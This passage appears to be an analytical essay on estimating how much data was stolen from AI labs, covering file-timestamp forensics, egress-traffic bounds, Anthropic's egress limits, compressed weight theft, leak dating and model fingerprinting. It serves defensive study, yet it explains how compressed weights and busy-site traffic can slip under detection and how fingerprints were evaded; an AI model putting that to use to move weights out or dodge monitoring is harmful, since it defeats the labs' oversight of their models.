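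The method uses the last-access time, which a file system can store for every file. Each new read overwrites the old time, so most investigators thought it too short-lived to be much help. But ordinary use can only move the time forward, and a few files account for most activity. Grier cites earlier research that found most files on a typical server went unread for as long as a year.

On a Linux machine that updates a file's last-access time at every read, a program that copies a folder has to read every file in it. This sets all their last-access times to roughly the time of the copying. Over the following months, people open some of the files again, which updates those files' times. An investigator then finds a *cutoff*, because no file has an earlier time than the copying, and a *cluster*, because many files still have the time of the copying.

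Suppose somebody copies a folder of 10,000 files on 1 March, and staff open 3,000 of them over the next 90 days. At the end of May, 7,000 files have a last-access time of 1 March, 3,000 have later times and none has an earlier one. In a similar folder that nobody copied, thousands of files would probably still have last-access times from January or the previous year.

Grier turned this into a score. For a suspected time *t*, the investigator leaves out anything created since then and counts:

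- *B*, the items last accessed before *t*;
- *E*, the items last accessed at *t* or within a short window after it, for which he suggests 10,000 seconds, or just under three hours;
- *A*, the items last accessed after that window.

The score is 0 if *B* is greater than 0. Otherwise it is

*E* / (*E* + *A*)

In the example, *B* is 0, *E* is 7,000 and *A* is 3,000, so the score is 0.7. The sample size is *E* + *A*, and a larger sample makes the score more trustworthy.

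The only serious alternative explanation is that some other program read everything at once, because coincidence is too unlikely in a sample this large. If staff had a 95% chance of opening any given file after 1 March and chose files independently, the probability that they would have opened all 10,000 is 0.95^10,000, or about 1 in 10^223.

In Grier's experiments on Windows XP, by contrast, copying a file did not change the file's last-access time. Copying a folder did update the folder's time, because Windows first has to list what is in it. Windows investigators therefore count folders rather than files. They have one timestamp to work with if the 10,000 files are all in one folder, and 2,001 if the files are spread over 2,000 subfolders inside one parent folder.

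This difference helps an investigator, who can see from the files' old access times how little people had been using them. Grier counts the files last accessed more than ten days before the suspected copying. If there are thousands, yet every folder has a later access time, something went through all the folders without opening those files, which people rarely do in ordinary work.

### The simulation and the real case

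Grier first simulated two folders, each with 1,000 items and about 100 accesses a day. He copied one on day 200 and examined both on day 300. The simulated users had opened more than half the items in each folder in the previous two weeks. The copied folder still had a clear cluster at day 200, and the other had none. The simulation shows that the reasoning works if people use files as unevenly as he assumed, but it cannot test that assumption.

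Grier then used the method on a real case. According to Dark Reading's *New Forensics Method May Nab Insider Thieves* (2012), a client had heard rumours that a fired employee had taken valuable files. He had been allowed to use those files for his job, so evidence that he had opened them would have done little to show theft. Grier calculated the score for five groups of folders at every point in the previous 180 days.

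| Folder | Folders inside it | Highest score | When | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q, the suspected one | About 6,000 | Over 0.3 | About 50 days earlier | Fitted the suspicion |
| R | About 7,000 | Over 0.9 | About 70 days earlier | Authorised copying |
| S | About 800 | 0 | – | No sign of copying |
| T | About 300 | 0 | – | No sign of copying |
| U | About 50 | 0 | – | No sign of copying |

The client suspected that copying had taken place 30 to 60 days earlier, and the cluster of access times in Q fell within that period. More than 50,000 other files in Q had older access times, so ordinary use was very unlikely to have produced the cluster.

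Folder R is the better evidence for the method, even though it had nothing to do with the theft. Nobody had suspected that anyone had copied R, but Grier looked into it and confirmed that someone had. There was no such confirmation for Q. Dark Reading reports that the client confronted the former employee and threatened legal action if the data ever appeared, but neither account mentions a confession or a recovered copy. R also shows that a cluster is not by itself evidence of theft, since R's cluster had an innocent cause.

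Measuring how often the method is wrong would take many cases in which it is known what was copied. Grier wanted to run a blind trial on real disks, but the standard collections of test disks did not come with a record of who had copied what. The *CFReDS Data Leakage Case*, a training exercise from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, does include a detailed account of what its fictional insider did, but it is only one case. A score of 0.7 also does not mean a 70% chance that someone copied the folder, because the score is not a probability.

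### Backups, scanners and switched-off timestamps

Grier answered his critics in *Track USB activity*, a thread on the Forensic Focus forum for investigators. One critic objected that a file search, or a command that lists every subfolder, can produce the same pattern as copying. Grier agreed that this was the most important question about his method and said that clusters were clues rather than proof. He suggested checking other folders on the same machine. If many of them also have a cluster, the cause is probably routine. If only the suspected folder has one, something unusual happened to it, and investigators can find out who was in the building at the time.

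He said that most corporate backup software didn't change the timestamps and that antivirus software usually didn't either. He added that most people in a typical office have never heard of a command line, let alone used one to search thousands of folders. That is much less reassuring at an AI lab, where engineers and their AI coding agents search whole repositories every day. A bulk read also erases any earlier cluster, so if a program reads everything in a folder each night, the only cluster will be from last night.

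A more basic difficulty is that many computers no longer keep full access times, because recording every read slows them down. In *Track USB activity*, Grier said that Windows Server 2003 generally recorded access times by default and Windows Server 2008 generally did not. When Windows 10 manages the setting itself, it records access times only if the system drive is 128 gigabytes or smaller, according to the user tutorial *How to Enable or Disable NTFS Last Access Time Stamp Updates*. Most laptops a lab buys today will have a larger drive. Cloud storage services generally don't keep a last-access time for each file by default either.

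Thierry and Müller explain that Linux, by default, updates a file's access time only if the old one is at least a day old or the file has changed since it was last read. A bulk copy should still leave a pattern, because most files in a large folder will have gone unread for more than a day. But a file that an engineer opened five hours before the copying may keep that earlier time, and one earlier time is enough to bring the strict score down to 0. Investigators would have to widen the window to about a day, which makes it harder to tell who was at work when the copying happened. Administrators can also turn access times off completely.

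Snapshots can make up for some of this. *Understanding Unix filesystem timestamps*, a practitioner's article, notes that on the OpenZFS file system a snapshot keeps the old access times after the live ones have changed. In the earlier example, a snapshot taken on 2 March could show the cluster with nearly all 10,000 files still in it.

Where the system records access times, the method suits large folders of research notes or old code that few programs scan. It reveals very little about a checkpoint in daily use, which may be one file with one timestamp, because the next server to load the model overwrites that timestamp. But if nobody has had a reason to open a checkpoint for two years and its last-access time is three weeks ago, the timestamp is worth investigating.

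Even looking at the evidence can damage it. Grier found that displaying a file's access time in Windows Explorer could change that time to the current one. He therefore recommends shutting the computer down and examining a copy of the disk with special tools. But shutting it down erases the memory, which held some of the best evidence in IBM's test. Investigators who want evidence from both the disk and the memory have to copy the memory first.

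### Evidence in a database's own storage

Labs also keep valuable material, such as experiment results and users' conversations, in databases. A database can keep an audit log of the commands it receives, but its administrator may be able to switch the log off or edit it. *Carving Database Storage to Detect and Trace Security Breaches*, by Wagner, Rasin and colleagues, describes DBDetective, a program that looks for evidence that is much harder to alter. It examines the raw contents of the database on disk and in memory and picks out anything that the logged commands don't account for.

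A database does not immediately erase a deleted row. It marks the row as deleted and reuses the space later. If a program finds a deleted row that none of the logged commands would have removed, a command is missing from the log. The database's index, a separate list for finding rows quickly, often keeps the old values longer than the table does.

In one test, Wagner and colleagues deleted two rows from a table of 100,000 and removed that command from the log, then deleted ten more and left the second command in. The program recovered all 12 deleted rows. It correctly flagged one of the two hidden deletions but attributed the other to the logged command, because that row also matched the command's conditions. This was enough to show that somebody had tampered with the log, though the program counted only half of the hidden deletions. In another test, new data had overwritten a deleted row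 by the third round of ordinary activity, but the index still held enough of the row to reveal the missing command.

These results are mainly about tampering. A thief only needs to read the data, and a hidden read leaves evidence only in memory. Wagner and colleagues found that after a query read an entire table in PostgreSQL, a widely used database, the table's last 32 pages (fixed blocks of data) stayed in memory. This was true for tables of 1,284 and about 77,000 pages. An investigator could tell that somebody had scanned the table, but not what they were looking for.

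Narrower searches revealed more. A query for item names between "aa" and "ab" returned 105 rows and left 102 pages of the table in memory. It also left two pages of the index, which showed roughly the range of names searched. A lab could use this kind of evidence to work out which part of a table a thief had read, even if the thief had removed the query from the log.

The lab needs copies of the memory from around the time of the theft, because new queries gradually push out the old data. Wagner and colleagues expect to catch most activity only if the memory is copied as often as its contents turn over. Copying 2.5 gigabytes took them about 31 seconds, so this is practical for a lab that plans ahead, but a lab that starts after discovering a theft will usually be too late. Examining the disk is slower. At the 1.1 megabytes per second they measured, a terabyte would take ten and a half days.

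The tests were small, and they did not measure how often the program would raise a false alarm on a busy database. The method also needs a log to compare with the storage. If the database never had one, investigators can still recover deleted rows and recently read pages but have no list of legitimate commands to compare them with.

### How the count depends on the investigation

The case for traces rests on other people being able to check them, which in practice they can do only partly. NIST's *Digital Investigation Techniques* (2022) warns that two examiners may find different subsets of the relevant evidence because there are often several ways to search for it. It adds that many methods have never been formally peer reviewed. Investigators come to trust them by trying them out and sharing the results. A second examiner can confirm that a particular record exists but may also find files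 the first one missed, so two competent examiners can arrive at different counts for the same theft.

The count also falls as time passes. Suppose an employee packs 5,000 files into an archive and uploads it from his laptop. An investigator who arrives on day 3 may find the archive's remains, a detailed journal, and a record of how much data the browser sent. By day 40 the relevant journal entries are probably gone and the 30-day network record has expired. By day 200 there may be only a list of attached drives and, with luck, a cluster of timestamps on the server. For the same theft, counting only what the traces support could give thousands of files on day 3 and none on day 200.

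A careful thief also leaves fewer traces than a careless one, so the count probably falls furthest below the truth for the most capable thieves. The count is a lower bound, though someone who defends this approach can accept all of this and still insist on evidence before accusing anyone. A lab that reports such a count should also say which machines the investigators examined, how soon they got to them and how far back each kind of trace went.

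## The case for reasoning from how much data could have left

Traces of a theft fade, so an estimate based on them depends on how soon investigators arrive, whereas the size of a checkpoint doesn't change. If its weights fill a terabyte, stealing all of them means moving a terabyte out of the building. If the lab can show that its network carried less than that, nobody sent out a complete copy over the network, even if the read log is gone and hundreds of people could have opened the file.

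This method can rule out the worst loss, which the other methods can rarely do. Even a careful thief has to move the data, and deleting a command history does not change how many bytes crossed the network. The CIA task force reasoned informally in this way when it cited the size of the Gold folder as one reason to think that WikiLeaks did not have it.

### What a connection can carry

The simplest calculation needs no traffic records. The most that can have left over a connection is its capacity multiplied by the time the thief had:

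*D* ≤ *R* × *T*

The amount of data that left cannot exceed the capacity of the link multiplied by the time available. A link of 1 gigabit per second carries 125 megabytes each second, so a 1-terabyte checkpoint takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. If an intruder had a login for six weeks, or about 3.6 million seconds, the link could have carried about 450 terabytes in that time, enough for 450 copies of the checkpoint.

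Capacity alone therefore rules out very little on a fast link. It rules out a single copy over six weeks only if the link is slower than about 2.2 megabits per second, barely enough for a video call. The calculation is more useful when the thief had little time. If a suspect's laptop was on an office wireless network at 50 megabits per second for three hours, at most 68 gigabytes can have left over that network.

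### Subtracting the legitimate traffic

A lab that measured its traffic can do better, because the total is the legitimate traffic plus whatever the thief sent:

stolen data = measured egress − legitimate egress

The lab may know the total almost exactly, but it has to estimate the legitimate part. The usual way is to look at what the same network sent on ordinary days, and the estimate is poor if those days differ a lot. The standard deviation measures how far a typical day is from the average. If *M* is the measured egress, *L* the average legitimate egress and *σ* the standard deviation, the lab can be about 95% confident that the stolen data came to no more than

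*M* − *L* + 1.64*σ*

This assumes that legitimate daily totals follow a bell curve and that the average comes from days without a theft.

Suppose a site sends 40 terabytes on an average day, with a standard deviation of 2 terabytes. The theft of a 1-terabyte checkpoint on such a day raises the total to 41 terabytes, which is half a standard deviation above average. About three ordinary days in ten are busier than that, so nobody would notice. Even if the site sent exactly 40 terabytes that day, the formula gives an upper bound of 3.3 terabytes on the amount stolen, so three complete copies could have left.

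Now suppose the checkpoint was on one machine that normally sends 5 gigabytes a day, with a standard deviation of 1 gigabyte. The same theft would raise that day's total to 1,005 gigabytes, which is 1,000 standard deviations above average. If the machine sent its usual 5 gigabytes, the upper bound on the theft is 1.6 gigabytes, or about one six-hundredth of the checkpoint.

The file is the same size in both cases, and only the place of measurement differs. The lab needs to measure traffic close to where the weights are stored, before it mixes with other traffic.

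Servers that hold model weights can send out very little data if they serve only text. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) estimate that an average user of a text model receives about ten pages, or 30 kilobytes, a day. For 100 million users that comes to 3 terabytes a day, or 6 gigabytes for each of 500 servers. If every user also received one image a day, the total would rise to about 153 terabytes, or 306 gigabytes per server, and a theft would be much harder to detect. These are rough estimates. They also point out that a server running a model does one predictable job, which makes odd traffic easier to spot, but that its load varies widely, which could hide a transfer.

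Investigators can reduce the uncertainty at a busy site by accounting for its traffic item by item instead of relying on an average. Suppose they match 40.8 of the day's 41 terabytes to backups, customers' requests and other known transfers, and the standard deviation of that figure is 0.1 terabytes. That leaves 0.2 terabytes unexplained, with an upper bound of about 0.36, so they can rule out a full copy that day. This method takes much longer, and it fails if the thief uploaded the data to a storage company the lab also uses and investigators counted the upload as a backup.

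The method is better at ruling out a theft than at proving one. An unexplained terabyte of outbound data could be a training dataset that an engineer sent to a supplier without telling anyone.

### Why adding up a month makes the test worse

If one day of site-wide traffic is too noisy, it is tempting to look at a whole month. But for a theft that happened on one day, this makes the test worse. When days vary independently, the standard deviation of a total grows with the square root of the number of days. Over 30 days it is

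2 × √30 ≈ 11 terabytes

The stolen checkpoint is still 1 terabyte, so over 30 days it falls from half a standard deviation to less than a tenth of one. Busy days also tend to cluster, for example after a product launch, which raises the standard deviation further. If traffic on all 30 days rose and fell together, the standard deviation would be 60 terabytes.

Adding up traffic over several days helps only if the theft continued over those days. Someone who took 1 terabyte every day for a month would have taken 30 terabytes, which is 2.7 standard deviations of the monthly total, although no single day stood out. Investigators who don't know how long a theft lasted should test several periods, from an hour to the whole intrusion.

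Measuring traffic over shorter periods makes a theft easier to detect, but helps much less than measuring it by machine. If the checkpoint left in 2.2 hours and traffic varied independently from hour to hour, the theft would put traffic for those hours about 1.6 standard deviations above average, compared with half a standard deviation over the longer period and 1,000 for a single machine. A lab that can record only one kind of detail should record traffic by machine.

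### The records that may survive

The records needed for this calculation are often kept longer than read logs, partly because they are much smaller. Network engineers also use them to plan capacity, and accountants need the bills.

| Record | What it counts | How finely it divides time | How finely it divides machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network flow summaries | Data sent between pairs of addresses | Usually between one minute and half an hour | Single machines, unless several share an address |
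| Router counters | All data through each port of a router | Often every five minutes, with older readings averaged over hours or days | One port, which may serve one machine or a whole building |
| Cloud bills | Outgoing data that the provider charges for | An hour, a day or a month, depending on the report | Often an account, service or region; single resources if the customer set this up |

A flow summary is the most useful of these because it also gives the destination. Many routers reduce processing by examining only a sample of packets (small blocks of transmitted data), for example one in every thousand. A terabyte takes about 670 million packets of ordinary size, so the sample would contain about 670,000, enough to estimate the total to within a fraction of a percent.

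Router counters record only totals, and averaging them over longer periods makes short transfers harder to see. A transfer that filled a 1-gigabit link for 2.2 hours is obvious in five-minute readings, but it adds only 93 megabits per second to a daily average and 3 to a monthly one. A lab that discovers a theft after a year may have only the averages left.

A cloud provider's bill may have the same weakness as the site-wide total if it combines every machine in an account. It can still include transfers that the lab's routers miss. When somebody downloads a file straight from cloud storage to a computer elsewhere, the data never crosses the lab's own network, but the provider usually charges for it. The bill may leave out free transfers, such as some between customers in the same region.

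The provider also keeps the bill on its own systems, where an intruder in the lab's network would find it hard to alter. A counter on a machine that the intruder controlled is much weaker evidence. Before relying on any records, investigators have to draw a boundary around every machine that held the weights and check that the records cover every connection across it. If they miss one, the total will be too low to serve as an upper bound on what was stolen.

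### Smaller copies

The calculation rules out only copies larger than the bound. It can therefore rule out a useful theft only if the bound is below the size of the smallest copy worth stealing, which may be much smaller than the file on the lab's disk.

Brown and colleagues report that weights can shrink to between a sixteenth and a hundredth of their usual size with little loss of quality. The usual size is 16 bits per parameter, or 2 terabytes for a model with a trillion parameters. The table applies these compression ratios to the two examples above.

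| Copy of a trillion-parameter model | Size | Time at 1 gigabit per second | Standard deviations, quiet machine | Standard deviations, whole site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits per parameter | 1 TB | 2.2 hours | 1,000 | 0.5 |
| 4 bits per parameter | 500 GB | 1.1 hours | 500 | 0.25 |
| A sixteenth of the 16-bit size | 125 GB | 17 minutes | 125 | 0.06 |
| A hundredth of the 16-bit size | 20 GB | Under 3 minutes | 20 | 0.01 |

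On the quiet machine, even the smallest copy stands out if it leaves in one day. On the busy site, the itemised account's bound of 0.36 terabytes would rule out the 1-terabyte and 500-gigabyte copies but not the other two.

The evidence for the smallest sizes is weak. Brown and colleagues ran their main test on a model with only 1.5 billion parameters. The copy that kept nearly all of its score on a general-knowledge test took 1.15 bits per parameter, which is closer to a fourteenth of the original size than a sixteenth. A 7-billion-parameter model did worse, with its score falling from 70.5 to 61.2 at about a seventh of its size, though that test had a smaller budget. They suggest that a 160-fold reduction may be possible for a 70-billion-parameter model, but they measured only how closely the compressed numbers matched the originals and did not fully test the model.

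Investigators should still allow for the smaller sizes, because if they underestimate how far a thief could shrink the weights, they may declare the weights safe when somebody has them. An overestimate will only leave them with more doubt than necessary.

Even if the most data that could have left is smaller than the model file, part of the file could still have been stolen. Brown and colleagues assume that a partial copy is worth far less than a complete one, which seems reasonable because a model's weights work only together. But a thief could take the parts on different days, so to rule out a complete copy, a lab has to bound the total that could have left over the entire period of access, not just on each day.

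### Slow transfers

A theft spread over a long period is harder to exclude. If a terabyte left the quiet machine evenly over a year, it would add 2.7 gigabytes a day to the normal 5. The year's traffic would be 1,000 gigabytes above the expected total, which has a standard deviation of only about 19, so in principle the theft would be obvious.

In practice, the lab would have to know that legitimate traffic had stayed the same. Gaining a few users might also raise a machine's traffic from 5 gigabytes a day to 7.7. If the thief was already taking data when the lab measured normal traffic, the baseline includes stolen data, and subtracting that baseline removes evidence of the theft. Investigators need a baseline from before the earliest plausible date of the intrusion, or one from a similar machine that never held the weights.

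A small copy taken over a long period is even harder to rule out. Twenty gigabytes spread over a year is about one standard deviation of the quiet machine's yearly total, so the calculation could not exclude it even with a perfect baseline. Brown and colleagues estimate that compression can reduce the time needed to send out a model from months to days. An intrusion too short to send out a complete uncompressed model may therefore have been long enough to send out a compressed one.

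### Limiting the flow in advance

A lab can make the calculation much more informative by limiting outgoing data before any theft. *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, an online post, argues that such a limit might protect model weights because they are very large files, even though it would be useless for protecting a dissident's emails or a company's source code. At the extreme, a lab could limit the total amount of data that anyone can upload.

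Suppose a lab limits total outbound traffic from the machines that hold its weights to 20 gigabytes a day. If the limit worked throughout a six-week intrusion, at most 840 gigabytes could have left. The lab can then rule out the theft of a 1-terabyte copy without any traffic records, but not a 500-gigabyte copy, which would take 25 days, or a 20-gigabyte copy, which would take one.

Anthropic introduced such limits in May 2025 with its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, a stricter set of safeguards that it first applied to its model Claude Opus 4. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes "egress bandwidth controls", which restrict the flow of data out of the secure computing environments that hold model weights. Security systems can block the traffic if unusual bandwidth use suggests that someone is taking the weights. Anthropic called the controls preliminary and experimental,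 whereas many of its other measures followed established practice.

In its announcement, Anthropic expected the limits eventually to become low enough that an attacker would find it very difficult to take the weights before being detected, even after seriously compromising its other systems. It did not claim to have reached this goal. It also thought it might one day have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection, and saw the limits as a step in that direction.

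Anthropic reported that setting the limits had the benefit of making its staff find out how data was leaving the company's internal systems. This knowledge also helps investigators, because a lab that understands its legitimate traffic can subtract more of it from the total, leaving a smaller amount that could have been stolen.

In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that its egress limits made taking "multi-terabyte" weights slower and easier to detect. It gave no rate then or in its May 2025 description, so an outsider cannot calculate how long a copy would take. The statement is also less reassuring if a useful copy can be much smaller than several terabytes. In August Anthropic again listed the limits among ten controls, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by the security blog ai.rud.is. The company withheld caveats on six of the ten without identifying which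 six, so the public cannot tell whether any of the caveats concerns egress.

Anthropic does not claim to stop sophisticated insiders, who include anyone who has, or can request, access to systems that process the weights, and these are the people best placed to take a copy. A limit on outgoing data may still slow them down, but an intruder with enough control might be able to raise a limit set in software. A hardware limit, which RAND asks for at level 4, is harder to change and gives investigators a more reliable upper bound on how much data could have left.

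### Copies that never cross the measured network

The calculation fails if someone copies the data to a removable drive and carries it out. Brown and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the attacker is not physically present. A lab that suspects an employee can't make that assumption, and has to rely on records of attached devices and on who could get to the machines.

A drive's capacity can still help a little with the estimate. If a laptop's records show that the only drive anyone attached was a 64-gigabyte model, nobody carried away a 1-terabyte file on it in one trip. But the drive could have held the 20-gigabyte copy in the table, and the thief could have used it again to take more.

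The lab's traffic records also don't cover copies held by other companies. In February 2026, Anthropic was offering its main models through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services. If somebody steals weights from a partner's machines, the data may leave over the partner's network without appearing in the lab's records. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a critical online post, argues that a lab's weights are no more secure than the companies that supply its computing.

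Anthropic's 2025 report required such partners to have security controls equivalent to its own. Its examples include audit logs, access approvals and protections against insiders, but not egress limits. The list may be incomplete, and a cloud company may have limits of its own. The lab would still need the partner's traffic records to calculate a bound after a suspected theft, so it should secure the right to see them in advance. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic expects protecting weights to become harder as it adds computing capacity at providers with uneven security.

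Companies that test models are another possible gap if they hold a copy of the weights. A lab cannot assume it knows all of a partner's connections, since neither Anthropic nor its testing partner Irregular initially knew that some evaluation machines were on the live internet, according to Mondaq's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds For Organizations Deploying AI Agents*. If the weights were in several places, the lab needs a separate bound on how much data could have left each one, because a bound for its own data centre does not cover copies held elsewhere.

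### Prompts, code and research results

The calculation is almost never useful for anything small. Sending out 250,000 copies of a 4-kilobyte system prompt would raise the quiet machine's daily traffic by only one standard deviation. Flow summaries don't help either, because the prompt fits in three packets, and a router that samples one packet in a thousand has about a 0.3% chance of recording any of them. No practical limit on outgoing data could prevent the theft, because a connection too slow to carry a prompt would also be too slow to carry a model's answers.

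Code is a slightly better case. A complete 2-gigabyte repository would equal two standard deviations of the quiet machine's traffic, which might justify a closer look. But engineers keep code on laptops, whose traffic is far less regular. A thief may also want only the few files that contain a new training method, which might total 50 kilobytes. A bound that rules out theft of the whole repository would not rule out theft of those files.

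Research results can leave without adding to the lab's outbound network traffic. In a later report that extends its security levels to "algorithmic insights", RAND argues that labs can still reduce the risk considerably with practical steps. These steps make a leak less likely but do not help anyone measure it afterwards.

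## The case for reasoning from copies that turn up later

A research memo is too small to show up in traffic totals, and a careful thief may leave no trace on a laptop. But if the memo turns up on a rival's server, the lab knows that a copy left. The CIA, for example, learned of its loss only from WikiLeaks. This evidence doesn't depend on the lab's records, so an intruder can't destroy it by deleting every log. It can also reveal a theft by a route that nobody at the lab was watching, such as a partner's servers.

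The contents of a found copy may also show roughly when someone took it and from which of the lab's stores. That can narrow 300 suspects to the few who could open one backup folder during a particular week.

People who favour this method can argue that a found copy is the firmest evidence a lab will ever get, even though the lab has to wait for one to turn up and none may. The lab can improve its chances of finding a copy by planting bait for a thief to use.

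### Dating a copy by its version

Most software teams keep a version history, which records every change to every file. Each version of a file is current only from the change that created it until the next one. If a leaked file matches one version exactly, and the thief copied it from the live folder, the copying must have happened in that period. When someone copied several files together, the time of copying has to fit all of their periods:

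latest start ≤ time of copying < earliest end

In an invented leak, investigators match three files to the lab's history.

| Leaked file | Matching version appeared | Next change |
|---|---|---|
| Training script | 5 March | 28 March |
| Evaluation notes | 12 March | 2 April |
| Settings file | 20 March | 15 April |

The newest change present in the leak dates from 20 March and the first change absent from it dates from 28 March, so the thief copied the files between those two dates. The more often people edit the files, the narrower the period. Investigators could date a complete copy of a repository with 50 evenly spaced changes a day to within half an hour, but if nobody has edited a folder for two years, the thief could have copied it at any time in those two years.

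If the leak lacks a file that staff added on 25 March, the theft may still have happened after that date, because the thief may not have taken it. Only an old version of a file that staff later changed is good evidence that the thief copied it before the change. If the periods when the leaked versions were current don't overlap, the thief copied files on more than one occasion or combined material from different stores, or somebody edited the files before they surfaced.

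The larger problem is that the thief may not have copied the live folder. Someone who copies a March backup in June gets the files as they were in March. The newest change in the stolen copy still gives the earliest possible date for the theft, but the first missing change no longer gives the latest possible date. The comparison instead dates the state of the store that the thief copied, which helps to identify the store. Small differences between stores, such as a file that exists only in the backup, can also help.

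### The CIA backup of March 2016

Prosecutors used this method against Joshua Schulte. They compared the files WikiLeaks published with the CIA's backups, and argued that the files came from a backup made on 3 March 2016. The published files matched the system as it was on that date and lacked later changes.

According to the computer's records, someone last opened that backup on 20 April, so the theft need not have happened on 3 March. Prosecutors said that Schulte restored the Confluence server to an earlier state that evening, which gave him back administrator rights the agency had removed. They said he then undid the change and deleted logs of what he had done.

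The case therefore needed three kinds of evidence. The version comparison identified the backup, the last-access time gave the day, and the restored server's records pointed to a person. An investigator with only the published files might have looked for odd behavior in early March, 48 days too early.

The defence mainly attacked the link between the backup and Schulte. His lawyers pointed to the network's weak protection and argued that the government had no direct evidence that he copied the files or carried them out. The first jury, in March 2020, could not agree on the main charges, and a second jury convicted him in July 2022. The conviction supports the prosecution's overall account, but jurors do not rule separately on whether a method of dating files is sound.

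### Two leaked models

Meta announced its LLaMA models in February 2023 and gave the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted a link on the forum 4chan that let anyone download the files. Meta acknowledged that some people had tried to get around its approval process, but it never publicly identified the leaker.

There was little doubt about what had leaked, because anyone with a legitimate copy could compare the two. But when many people hold identical copies of a file, no one can tell from the file which of them passed it on. The date did not help much either, because the weights did not change between downloads.

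In January 2024 an anonymous user posted a model called "miqu" on Hugging Face. Its answers resembled those of a commercial model from Mistral, a French AI company, and users soon guessed that it came from there. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked it. He described it as an old model that Mistral had built by further training Llama 2, Meta's openly released model.

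Mensch also said that the leaked copy was quantised and *watermarked*, meaning it contained a hidden identifying pattern. He did not explain the watermark or say whether Mistral used it to trace the leak. If a company gives each customer a slightly different copy, it can trace a leaked copy to the customer who received it without any access log. This works only while each copy stays with one customer. If 50 engineers at that customer can open the file, the watermark narrows the search to 50 people.

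Both companies had deliberately sent their weights to outsiders, so neither case was an intrusion into a lab. In both cases, the person who took the model also wanted others to have it.

### Comparing weights directly

The simplest way to identify a leaked file is a checksum, a short code computed from its contents. Matching checksums are nearly conclusive, but changing a single number in the file changes the code. A quantised copy won't match the original, and neither will a stolen model that the thief has trained further. For these, investigators need a *model fingerprint*, a measurable property of a model that can show whether another model derives from it.

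*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed, Kuditipudi and Liang, 2025) describes one way to test whether two models were trained separately. Training starts from random numbers, and the tests check whether the two models started from separate sets. If they did not, one model derives from the other or both have a common ancestor.

One version relies on a model's internal units having no natural order. Swapping two units, along with their connections, leaves the model's answers exactly the same. Two models that started separately would therefore have matching units in the same positions only by chance, but a stolen copy's units usually stay in the same positions as the original's, even after more training.

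The test measures how similar two models are, unit by unit. It then shuffles the units of one model many times and measures the similarity again after each shuffle. The result is a *p-value*, the chance of a match at least this good between unrelated models:

*p* = (1 + number of shuffled copies at least as similar) / (1 + number of shuffled copies)

If the original matches better than all 99 shuffled copies, *p* is 1/100. An investigator who treats a *p* of 1/100 or lower as a match will wrongly accuse at most one unrelated model in a hundred. More shuffles allow a stricter threshold.

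Zhu and colleagues ran their tests on all 210 pairs of 21 models with publicly available weights and correctly identified every related pair. They also found that miqu derived from Llama 2, as Mensch had said.

A thief could defeat this version by shuffling the units, so they built a second test for that case. It pairs units in the two models by how they respond to the same text, then checks whether different parts of a layer produce the same pairing. The test still worked after they retrained individual layers from scratch. It could also identify which parts of a smaller Llama model Meta had taken from a larger one. The second test has no guaranteed error rate, although in their experiments its results behaved much like true p-values.

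A match can still mislead if the lab built its own model on public weights. Miqu was built on Llama 2, so any other descendant of Llama 2 would match it even if nobody had copied anything from Mistral. Investigators also have to compare the suspect model with the public ancestor, and look for similarities to the lab's model that did not come from that ancestor.

### When only the answers are available

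A company that runs a stolen model will probably not let anyone examine the weights. Investigators may only be able to send the model questions, as any customer can.

Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues found a test for this situation in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025). A palimpsest is a manuscript that has been scraped and written over but still shows faint marks of the older text. Language models similarly remember text from late in training better than text from early on. If a lab shuffled its training data at random, only a model that depends on that training run should have memory that tracks the shuffled order.

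The lab gives the suspect model passages from its own training data and records the probability the model assigns to each one. The lab then checks whether passages that came later in the training order tend to get higher probabilities. For an unrelated model, the order is a random shuffle, so the lab can calculate exactly how unlikely a given correlation would be.

The tests covered more than 40 models that people had made by further training Pythia and OLMo, two model families with public training records. The models had between 1 billion and 12 billion parameters. In all but six cases the p-value was around one in 100 million or lower, so the method usually still worked after ordinary further training.

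The test works only if the lab has a record of its training order and the suspect's service reveals probabilities, which many commercial services don't. Kuditipudi and colleagues also tested two methods that need only the text the suspect model produces. One compares that text with passages from the training data and needs several hundred thousand tokens (words or pieces of words). The other can work with a few hundred tokens, but the lab first has to repeat the last part of its training, for example the final 1%, on reshuffled data. For a very large model, even 1% could be expensive.

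A lab can instead plant a fingerprint by training the model to give an odd answer to a secret question. A thief who expects this can try to evade detection. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025), Nasery and colleagues attacked ten recent fingerprinting schemes and evaded all ten while keeping the model useful. A positive result from a well-designed test is still strong evidence of a link, but a negative result does little to clear a suspect who had the time and skill to hide the link.

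### Resemblance from distillation

Two models can resemble each other because of *distillation*, in which a company sends a rival's model a large number of questions, collects the answers and trains its own model on them. This doesn't require access to the rival's weights. The new model may still pick up the rival model's reasoning style, common phrases and mistakes, and may even give the rival's name as its own.

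In January 2025, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek released versions of several existing Llama and Qwen models that it had trained on about 800,000 examples prepared with its own model, R1. These versions reason in a style like R1's, but their weights come from Llama and Qwen. Someone who judged them by their answers alone might conclude that they were copies of R1.

Comparing weights avoids this mistake. Shuffling the rival's internal units does not change its answers, so a model that learned only from those answers cannot learn the order of the units. It should match shuffled copies of the rival as well as it matches the original.

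The palimpsest test is less decisive when the suspect model may have been distilled from the lab's model. A model's answers can carry faint marks of its training order, and another model trained on enough of them could in principle inherit some. A positive result shows that the suspect depends on the lab's training run, but investigators would still have to find out whether it was made from the weights or the answers. Distillation may break a lab's terms of service and do it real commercial harm, but it differs from a theft of weights and needs a different remedy, because a lab can close the accounts that are collecting answers but cannot recall a stolen file.

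### Planting something for the thief to use

Fingerprints don't work for code, prompts or research notes. For these a lab can plant *canaries*, unique items such as web addresses or passwords that no legitimate user has a reason to use. If one is used, the lab knows that a person or program has read the material around it.

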